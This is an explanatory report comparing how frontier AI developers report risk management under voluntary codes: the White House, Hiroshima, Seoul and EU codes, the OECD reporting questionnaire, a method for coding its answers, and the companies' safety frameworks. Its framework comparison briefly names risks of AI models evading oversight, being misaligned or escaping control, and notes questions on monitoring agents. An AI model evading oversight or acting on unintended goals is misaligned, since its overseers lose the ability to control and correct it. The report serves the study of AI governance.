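# Comparing frontier AI developers' self-reported risk management under voluntary codes of conduct

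## The voluntary codes and the reports companies publish under them

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Since 2023 governments have pressed these companies, often through voluntary codes, to manage the risks of their models, from biased outputs to help with building weapons. A voluntary code is a published set of commitments that a company chooses to accept and that carries no legal penalty of its own. The public learns about a company's conduct largely from self-reports, which are the company's own accounts of its practices, published without an outside check of their substance.

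Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that voluntary commitments let companies try different ways of meeting them and work to one standard across countries with different legal systems. They also describe how these commitments can fail: a company can stay out, sign and change nothing, carry out only part of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody outside can check. Signing alone may give the impression that the company has done something. Before reading a self-report, it therefore helps to know exactly what the company promised and whether anyone else looked at the report.

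Four codes matter most for frontier developers. They overlap a good deal because the later ones repeat wording from the earlier ones.

### The White House commitments (2023–2024)

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies.

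The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) contains eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. On safety, companies agree to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses), and to share information about risks with governments and each other. On security, they agree to protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. On trust, they agree to develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images, to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, to research societal risks such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

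The sixth commitment, public reporting, bears most directly on self-reports. Companies promise to publish a report for every significant new model release within scope, covering the safety evaluations they ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible.

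The phrase "within scope" limits which models the commitments cover. The July 2023 text covered models more powerful than any the industry had then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September text covers models more powerful than the signatory's own current best. Under that wording, a smaller or cheaper model that is no more powerful than the company's best falls outside the commitments, however many people use it.

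Nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments, which Wang and colleagues regard as the main design flaw. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments remained in place after the Biden administration's executive order on AI was revoked.

### The Hiroshima code (2023)

The G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023. Their leaders agreed on an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's timeline, *Hiroshima AI Process*.

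The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* consists of 11 actions. Anyone who has read the White House text will recognise most of them: testing before release, public reports on capabilities and limitations, information sharing, protection of model weights, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and AI for the world's great problems. Four go further than the White House list. Developers should

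- watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
- disclose their governance and risk management policies;
- help develop technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them;
- manage the quality of their training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The list of risks to test for is also longer. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, it includes threats to democratic values and the possibility that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or community.

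Most of the code is worded in terms of "should" and "as appropriate", and the G7 describes it as voluntary guidance for use while governments work on more lasting rules. It has no signatory list. The G7 said only that organisations "may endorse" it, which left companies to decide how. Inflection AI, for example, published a statement titled *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI*. The G7 also promised to develop monitoring tools, which led to the OECD questionnaire described below, and filing a report there is now the closest equivalent to signing the code.

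### The Seoul commitments (2024)

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a further set of commitments from 16 organisations. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the full text and the list of signatories, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) from China. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

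The Seoul text is narrower than the Hiroshima code and much more specific. It concerns severe risks from frontier models, and each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The signatories agreed that their frameworks would work roughly as follows:

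1. The company assesses the risks of a model before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explains how it chose them, and checks whether a model has crossed them or is getting close.
3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds.
4. It lays down in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

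Signatories also agreed to assign staff and resources to this work, to be open about how they carry it out, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking it.

A definition near the end of the text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which gives outsiders a firmer standard for judging a company than the earlier codes do. But the company still chooses the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards suffice. It may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

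The Seoul signatories also affirm a list of "current best practices" that repeats the eight White House commitments almost item for item. Mistral, xAI and Zhipu never signed the White House commitments, but they made much the same promises in Seoul.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve developers that published a framework after the summit. Six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, still had none in December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models.

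### The EU code of practice (2025)

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is one way for companies to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties apply to every company that provides a general-purpose model in Europe. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must still meet the same duties and prove its compliance another way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty.

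Independent experts drafted the code in three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 of the Act and concern all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that those duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and that the Commission's AI Office enforces them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones.

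The list of signatories to the EU code has changed, so any statement that a company "has signed" it needs a date. Writing for Euronews on 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names plus xAI.

### The OECD questionnaire

The G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, for a way to monitor use of the Hiroshima code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with outside experts and tested it on 20 organisations from ten countries in the summer of 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD launched the finished version on 7 February 2025.

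Some of the companies that would answer the questions helped to write them. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the contributors, along with research institutes and SaferAI, a civil society group. The companies' involvement did not necessarily weaken the questions.

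There are 39 questions under seven themes, between two and eight to a theme by the count of Brookings, the Washington think tank. The law firm Covington summarised them on its blog, Inside Global Tech:

1. Risk identification and evaluation: how the company classifies risks, finds them and runs tests.
2. Risk management and information security: data quality, privacy, intellectual property and the protection of AI systems.
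3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems: which reports and technical documents the company publishes.
4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency: who is responsible, how the company trains staff and how it responds to incidents.
5. Content authentication and provenance: labels, watermarks and notices that tell people they are dealing with AI.
6. Research and investment to advance AI safety and mitigate societal risks.
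7. Advancing human and global interests: digital literacy and beneficial uses of AI.

Each theme corresponds to one or more of the code's 11 actions. The transparency theme, for instance, covers actions 3, 4, 5, 10 and 11.

Companies answer in free text. The OECD form includes questions such as "How often are security measures reviewed?" and "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" A company could deal with either in a few words or write a page. Among the first reports, Ema and colleagues found one of around 10 pages and another of about 60. (Version 2.0 of the questionnaire, which the OECD opened in 2026, relies more on tick boxes.)

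OECD staff check only that the organisation submitting a report is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links open. The OECD states that it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". If a company answers the question about insider threats by saying that it has a detection programme and linking to a policy page, the OECD confirms that the answer is there and that the page loads. Readers have only the company's word on whether the programme exists, how many people run it and whether it has ever caught anyone. A company that honestly answered "not yet implemented" would pass the same check.

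The organisation must attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and it must report again at least every 12 months. The OECD may ask for supporting material that stays private. It may also remove an organisation whose information proves inaccurate or whose conduct does not match its report, according to the FAQ in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. But since nobody at the OECD routinely examines the substance of the reports, evidence for such a removal would probably have to come from a journalist, a regulator or a whistleblower. The OECD states that a place on its list is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

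The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. By November there were 24, from organisations in eight countries. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists all 24 organisations, of which nine are Japanese and seven American. Most are not frontier developers, and one is a preparatory school in South Korea. The five frontier developers are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon's report came after April, later than the other four. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 23 pages.

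### Which companies signed what

The table covers eleven large AI developers. The White House column follows the list in Wang and colleagues, the Seoul column combines the original 16 names with the four from February 2025, and the EU column follows the Commission's list as of September 2026. Because the Hiroshima code has no signatories, its column shows whether a company had filed a HAIP report by November 2025.

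| Company | White House | Hiroshima (HAIP report) | Seoul | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | Safety and Security chapter only |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
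| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
| Z.ai | No | No | Yes (as Zhipu.ai) | No |

A "No" means only that the company is missing from the list in question. Neither a "No" nor a "Yes" shows whether the company has the practice. Meta and Mistral both helped design the OECD questionnaire, but neither had filed a report by November 2025.

The five companies that filed HAIP reports are all American, and they are the same five that accepted all the other codes in full. A comparison based only on HAIP reports leaves out Meta, xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer, so readers need other documents to assess those companies.

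### HAIP reports, safety frameworks and system cards

Three kinds of document come up again and again in any comparison of these companies, and they answer different questions.

A HAIP report is a company's published answers to the OECD questionnaire. It mostly describes how the company works in general, and the company should renew it every year.

A safety framework, the document that the Seoul signatories promised, contains rules for situations that may not have arisen yet. It is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company says it will strengthen its safeguards or respond in some other stated way. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three such policies and found that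 all of them include conditions for halting development or deployment, a schedule of tests meant to reveal everything a model can do, and an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

Companies publish a system card, or model card, with a particular model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. A company can use the card to meet the sixth White House commitment and action 3 of the Hiroshima code.

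On biological weapons, for example, a company would state in its safety framework how much help a model could give a would-be weapon maker before stronger safeguards become necessary. It would report in the system card how one model did on tests of that ability, and describe in its HAIP report how it decides what to test for. Someone checking whether the company kept to its own threshold needs to compare the framework with the system card, and the HAIP report will rarely be enough to tell.

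The documents are also not independent of each other. Microsoft's staff told Ema and colleagues that the company built its HAIP report from its Frontier Governance Framework, its Responsible AI Transparency Report and its internal Responsible AI Standard. Other companies said in interviews that they had filled in the questionnaire mainly by rearranging material they had already published. Agreement between a company's HAIP report and its safety framework is therefore weak evidence that a practice exists, because the company may have copied one into the other.

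## Making the reports comparable

The five frontier developers' HAIP reports are all titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and follow the same questionnaire, but they vary widely in length. Bogen and colleagues counted 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI, 28 for Google, 23 for Amazon and 10 for Anthropic. A reader might take the longest report as a sign of careful risk management and the shortest as a sign of neglect.

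The questionnaire sets no page limit, so the length of a report depends largely on how much text the company chose to put into the form. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, yet its report is 43 pages long, longer than OpenAI's or Google's. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, filed 22 pages, more than twice as many as Anthropic.

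Anthropic wrote very little in its report. In 36 of its 39 answers, it refers the reader to other material, nearly always its Transparency Hub, a part of its website that describes how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. The OECD's own questions take up much of the report's ten pages. Microsoft wrote far more, and even its answer on how it classifies risks opens with context about its support for the G7's and the OECD's work. Copying the hub into the form would make Anthropic's report much longer without changing the company's practices.

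### Preparing a report for comparison

Before comparing two reports, a reader needs to know when each company wrote its report, which models it covers and where to find the answers.

The OECD has put some reports online in two copies with different dates. Anthropic (2025) is dated 15 April 2025 on the OECD's website but 22 April in the PDF. Amazon's report is dated 31 October 2025 on the website but 4 November in the PDF. A week makes little difference, but Anthropic's report and Amazon's are six months apart. The April 2025 reports take their examples from models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so a reader who wants to know how a company tested a later model needs a later report or that model's system card.

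The reports also differ in scope. Amazon writes that it builds and uses AI across many of its businesses but that its report focuses on Nova, its own family of models. A "yes" from Amazon may therefore not hold for its other AI systems. OpenAI mostly describes the whole company and uses individual models as examples. It reports, for instance, that it had more than 100 outsiders red-team GPT-4o before launch, but the next model may not get the same effort.

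A company can rewrite a linked page at any time without filing a new report, so the reader should save a dated copy of every page that an answer relies on. Anthropic last updated its Transparency Hub on 23 July 2026, 15 months after it filed the April 2025 report that links there. At least one heading has changed. The report refers to a section called "Responsible Scaling Policy", and the hub now has one called "Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework". Anyone who follows the link today reads something other than what Anthropic originally offered as its answer. A web archive may hold a copy from nearer the filing date. If so, it is worth keeping both versions, because the differences show how the company's account has changed.

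The reader also has to separate current practices from plans, and the verbs are the best guide. OpenAI says it "worked with" outside testers before it launched GPT-4o, which describes a past action. Google says it "may use additional external evaluators" when it needs particular expertise, which does not commit it to doing so. Standing rules fall in between. For example, OpenAI states that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. Such a rule can be in force for years before any model triggers it, so it helps to note whether the company names a case where it applied the rule.

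After that, each answer gets one of four marks:

- Specific: the answer contains a number, a date, an outside party that took part, or a rule for what the company does at a named threshold.
- General: the company states that it has the practice, or describes it, without giving any of those details.
- Link only: the company sends the reader elsewhere and states nothing itself.
- Absent: the field is empty, or the text does not address the question.

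The definition of "specific" is deliberately mechanical so that two people who code the same report separately should give nearly the same marks. Where they disagree, the wording of the answer is usually worth rereading. The marks measure how much detail an answer gives that an outsider could check, not the quality of the practice, since a company can do excellent work and describe it vaguely.

### Coding the risk identification theme

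The first theme of the questionnaire has eight questions, from how a company classifies risks to how it works with others to reduce them. The table shows coded answers from three of the five frontier developers, all of which filed within a few days of each other in April 2025. The coding is based only on the text of the reports.

| Question | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| a. Classifying risks | Link only | General: a risk taxonomy and two kinds of threshold | Specific: what must happen at "High" and "Critical" |
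| b. Finding and evaluating risks | Link only | Specific: tests that raise an alert before a threshold | General: methods listed by stage |
| c. Testing before release | Link only | Specific: outside hackers at the DEF CON conference | Specific: over 100 outside testers for GPT-4o |
| d. Using incident reports | General: "yes" | General: "yes", with details in the comments box | General: "yes" |
| e. Metrics, reporting channels and rewards | Link only | Specific: reward programme since 2010 | Specific: rewards through the platform Bugcrowd |
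| f. Outside experts | Link only | Specific: time that outside groups spent testing | Specific, by reference to answer c |
| g. Technical standards | Link only | Specific: a benchmark built with MLCommons | Specific: eight outside initiatives named |
| h. Working with others on risks | Link only | Specific: a security coalition launched in 2024 | Specific: 2024 agreements with US and UK institutes |

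Several of these marks need a note beside them.

Question d allows only "yes" or "no", and all three companies answered "yes". Google added to its answer in the comments box at the end of the theme, mentioning an agreement to exchange information about threats with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That comment raises its mark to "specific", which a coder who skips the comments box would miss.

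Question e asks about metrics and their caveats, channels for reporting problems, and rewards for people who report them. OpenAI gives caveats, for instance that some risks are hard to quantify. Google describes its metrics and its reward programme at some length but names no caveats. Both companies still get "specific" for the question as a whole, so anyone interested in metrics would do better to mark each part separately.

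An answer on standards can count as "specific" and still give little information. OpenAI lists eight groups and initiatives but says almost nothing about what it contributed to them. Google describes its part in several projects, including a safety benchmark with more than 24,000 prompts. The two answers get the same mark under the rule because an outsider could check both, but Google's is clearly more informative.

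OpenAI answers question f with "Yes" and a reference to its answer to question c. That answer names outside testers, so the mark for question c also applies to question f. According to Bogen and colleagues, about a third of first-round reports rely on such cross-references. A coder who reads each answer in isolation will undercount what those organisations disclosed.

The Anthropic column has seven pointers and one "yes", which makes it look worst by far, but the pointers lead to just five sections of the hub, on risk identification, internal and external risk assessments, post-deployment monitoring, information sharing and technical standards. Anthropic uses the section on risk assessments to answer, or partly answer, four different questions. For each question, the coder should look in that section for a passage that addresses it and mark that passage, rather than give all four the same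 mark because the section as a whole is detailed.

The hub's text on the Responsible Scaling Policy shows how marks change at this stage. Anthropic points to it elsewhere in the report, when the OECD asks whether the company communicates its risk management policies to the public. Based on the report alone, that answer is marked "link only". In a PDF copy of the hub, Anthropic says it matches safeguards to the risks it has identified and will add security and deployment safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. This raises the mark to "general", because the passage gives the rule without naming a threshold. The thresholds are in the policy, one link further on, and a coder who reads that far can change the mark to "specific".

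It is best to enter the new marks in a second column, with the date of the copy, and leave the first column unchanged. The first column records what the company put in the form it attested to the OECD, and the second records what a reader can find by also following the links. The two columns will differ on almost every question for Anthropic, and much less for Google and OpenAI. Most of the apparent gap between the companies in the table therefore comes from whether they put their text in the form or on linked pages. The content of those pages will determine whether a gap remains.

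Microsoft's and Amazon's reports need the same treatment before the table can include them. Amazon's column would also need a note that its answers date from the autumn and concern the Nova models.

### Three studies of the first round

Three research teams have studied the first round of reports. None of them set out to test whether the companies' statements are true.

The OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito), on 25 September 2025. It summarises, theme by theme, the practices described in 20 submissions. In its press release, the OECD (2025) highlighted that many organisations are developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain how a model behaves. That finding rests on self-reports, mostly from organisations that are not frontier developers,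 and may not hold for frontier developers.

The analysis does not include Amazon, whose report was one of five first-round reports published after the paper. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives the mistaken impression that the paper covers all 25 reports from that round.

According to a summary by Bogen and colleagues, Ema and colleagues at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 organisations that had filed reports, mostly Japanese companies plus four American ones, and then held a consultation meeting. Participants gave a range of reasons for taking part and raised concerns about how to balance flexible questions with a standard format. They objected when the researchers proposed a system for ranking or scoring the reports. Interviews can show why a report looks the way it does, which readers can't learn from the report alone. But everyone interviewed had chosen to take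 part and had finished the questionnaire, so the study reveals little about why other companies stayed away.

Bogen and colleagues tried to fill that gap in the study Brookings published in January 2026. They reviewed all 24 reports available by late November 2025, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, members of civil society, and practitioners at major developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). The survey had between 8 and 20 questions, depending on how well respondents knew the framework and whether their organisation had filed. The team sought out people who had never filed a report or barely knew the framework.

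Among respondents who stated their affiliation, researchers were the largest group. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The survey is therefore better evidence of what potential readers want than of what companies do. The team's counts from the reports are more reliable, because anyone with the same 24 documents can repeat them.

Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, 10 mixed company-wide policies with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about a specific model. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers, while the rest combined the two or did something else. Companies told the OECD they had been unsure which approach it wanted. Two reports picked at random therefore have a good chance of describing different things in answer to the same question.

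A third of the organisations used links extensively. Bogen and colleagues distinguish links that add detail to an answer from links that replace the answer, and found that larger firms with a lot of published documentation used links more than small ones. Comparing the forms alone will therefore tend to underrate the largest companies.

The reports contain few numbers. Organisations described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave an error rate or benchmark score that would help an outsider judge the quality of the work. Most did not clearly separate what they already do from what they plan or are trying out. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which ask only whether an organisation does something. On privacy, for example, companies tended to reply that they have policies but said little about how they mask personal details in training data.

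Bogen and colleagues also observe that the companies building large general-purpose models face the most public scrutiny and have the most capacity to answer in detail, yet "may paradoxically provide less granular information", steering readers to documents that the companies publish and control themselves. This may well be a deliberate choice in some cases. But a company that already has a system card and a safety framework online may also see no point in typing them out again, which would fit what companies told Ema and colleagues about reusing published material. Readers cannot tell from the form alone which explanation is right. It is reasonable to hold a missing detail against a company only after looking for it in the linked documents.

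### Why companies report, and the case for flexible questions

Filing a report takes staff time, but Bogen and colleagues found that it also has benefits, some of them internal. Filling in the form can prompt a company to work out who is responsible for what, gather scattered policies in one place and notice gaps. This may lead to real improvements at a company with immature processes, while one with mature processes may gain little more than a chance for its teams to exchange information.

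Other benefits depend on people reading the report. It can improve a company's standing with customers, regulators and potential recruits, and give the company some say in how governance frameworks develop. Some smaller developers mixed real content with promotion, or cited a long list of standards to look more mature than their size would suggest. When a company writes partly for customers, readers should expect it to select favourable facts, even if every statement is true.

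These motives do not all favour comparability. A format that makes differences in practice visible helps companies with better practices than their rivals and disadvantages those with weaker ones. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies with better practices have less reason to file if outsiders cannot tell the reports apart. The objections that Ema and colleagues met when they proposed scores could have come from fear of exposure, but also from a reasonable concern that one score cannot fairly represent both a consultancy and a conglomerate whose business runs from chips to cloud services.

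That worry is the main argument for flexible questions. The first round included 18 large enterprises and three organisations with fewer than ten employees. Some train models, some resell or install them, and some only give advice. A consultancy has no training data to describe, and a business software supplier's customers may control the data. If the OECD required all of them to answer the same detailed questions, many answers would be irrelevant or misleading, and some organisations would not submit a report.

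The argument works well for the group as a whole but less well for the five frontier developers, which are alike enough to answer a common set of detailed questions without much distortion. Flexibility also burdens the small organisations it should help most. People told Bogen and colleagues that deciding what to include, and how to measure and present it, takes time that a small company may not have.

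Bogen and colleagues propose that the OECD keep some open questions, add structured ones, and tell developers, deployers and advisers which questions apply to them. Companies would answer in the form itself, even if that meant copying text they had already published, and would briefly explain any link. They would also give some figures, separate current practices from planned ones, and state which parts of the report an independent auditor had examined.

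### Version 2.0 of the questionnaire

The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new version should be simpler to complete, especially for small and medium-sized enterprises, and it takes account of an organisation's role. Companies again helped design it. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft said it had contributed to the informal OECD-led task force that developed the new version.

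The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, many with several parts. An organisation first ticks whether it is answering as a model developer, an application developer or a deployer, and symbols beside each question show which roles it is meant for. This resolves much of the first round's confusion about which role organisations were answering in. Most questions combine checkboxes with space for an explanation.

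The questions on the theme coded above improve. The old yes-or-no question on incident reports becomes a tick box plus an open question about how the organisation uses such reports to identify and correct new problems. The three-part question on metrics, reporting channels and rewards becomes separate questions. A new question covers how the organisation sets the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable, with a reference to the Seoul commitments. Another covers how it decides to deploy a model, including who has the authority, what evidence they need and who must sign off.

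The OECD also added questions on agentic AI, systems that use tools to plan and act with some autonomy. Organisations tick whether they limit what an agent may do, require human approval for sensitive actions, monitor agents and log their actions. They may also tick "Not currently implemented". A question elsewhere in the form covers how they assess the risks of several agents interacting. The 2025 questionnaire had no questions specifically about agents, so it should not count against a company if its 2025 report doesn't mention them.

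Tick boxes make answers easy to compare, but they can hide differences that free text would reveal. One question is which kinds of information an organisation publishes "for any of your AI products". A company that publishes red-teaming results for one product out of ten can tick the same box as a company that publishes them for all ten. The question on security during testing likewise covers any AI technology that the organisation develops or deploys. Readers have to work out what each tick covers from the explanation next to it or from the linked documents.

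The form does little about missing numbers either. Most questions come with a field for "Tools used / Metrics used", where the organisation can name entries from an OECD catalogue without reporting any results. The question about telling users that they are dealing with AI includes a prompt to note whether a measure is still in planning or testing, but there is no such prompt for most other practices. The form also has no field for stating which parts of the report an auditor has checked.

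More than 50 organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0 by the launch, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral AI. The OECD's list of published reports shows who followed through. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports with reporting periods in the second or third quarter of the year, presumably most of them on the new form. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere are on the list. Google probably is too, because one American entry has no name, and the entry for Google's 2025 report lacks a name in the same way. Amazon and Mistral had no 2026 report on the list despite their pledges. Nine of the 31 reports came from France, which had no reports in the first round.

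All 31 reports have the same publication date, even though Anthropic's report is for the second quarter and Microsoft's and OpenAI's are for the third. For 2026 reports, the reporting period is therefore a better guide to the age of the information than the publication date. Comparing a company's 2026 report with its 2025 one also requires matching the old questions to the new ones and comparing answers only where the questions ask for the same thing. If a company answered a question with a link in 2025 and ticked six boxes in 2026, the difference may be due more to the new form than to a change in the company's practices. The OECD plans to use the reports it received by 1 September 2026 in its next review.

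## Comparing how companies identify, evaluate and reduce risk

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early summary of the first HAIP reports, found that larger companies write more about systemic risks, such as societal bias or large-scale misuse, while smaller organisations concentrate on risks specific to their sector. This difference probably has more to do with what the organisations make than with how careful they are. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so its developer has a wide range of risks to consider. A small firm that sells one diagnostic tool to hospitals doesn't need to assess election interference, but it does need to know how often the tool misses a tumour.

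Organisations differ in what they mean by "systemic" risk. The OECD's examples include bias, which is not among the four kinds of risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on how the company meets new AI laws. That document uses the term for risks of severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Two companies that both report on systemic risks may therefore be writing about different things.

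According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations that develop highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards, and larger technology firms have more advanced ways of evaluating risk. All participants reported several layers of protection, so having them does not distinguish one company from another. They test in secure environments, release systems gradually, filter data, fine-tune models and moderate outputs. Differences between frontier developers are easier to see in their safety frameworks, which contain the actual thresholds.

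### The frameworks in force

At least twelve developers have published safety frameworks, and they borrow from each other. In the notes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for which risks to track, and says its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. A procedure that appears in several frameworks may therefore have a single origin, so its popularity is weak evidence that it works.

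OpenAI has two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework is its own policy on the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, covers its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code of practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Any comparison needs version numbers because the texts change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version since February. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from 17 April. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is older, at version 2 from April 2025, but OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

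| | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Google: Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
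| How thresholds are defined | By what a model can do, at a "High" and a "Critical" level | By what a model can do, in three tiers (none yet for manipulation) | By what AI can do and, for misalignment, how people use it | By "Critical Capability Levels", with lower "Tracked" levels for some risks |
| When tests are run | Before each covered deployment; during development if forecasts justify it | Before deployment, with lighter checks later | No fixed test schedule; results appear in a Risk Report every 3–6 months, with extra analyses for some models | Before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again after material gains in capability |
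| What crossing a threshold triggers | High: security controls, and for weapons and cyber also safeguards before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate standards | No release unless safeguards bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | The safeguards Anthropic plans for that threshold, and a public risk analysis | Security for the model's weights, and a review before release; at a critical level, also a safety case |
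| Models used only inside the company | Covers major internal agents, and Critical models during development | Covers some, for the risk that a model evades oversight | Covers those whose misalignment or research risks go well beyond earlier models' | Covers high-risk internal uses for research and misalignment risks; misuse safeguards apply only to external release |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A misaligned model is one that acts on goals its developers did not intend.

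The Anthropic column needs the most careful reading because it has two lists of safeguards for each threshold. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and the second covers what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's plans for itself can fall well short of what it recommends for the industry. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends, but does not itself promise, that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

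Anthropic commits to stricter terms in some cases. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

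OpenAI and Google also take rivals into account. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

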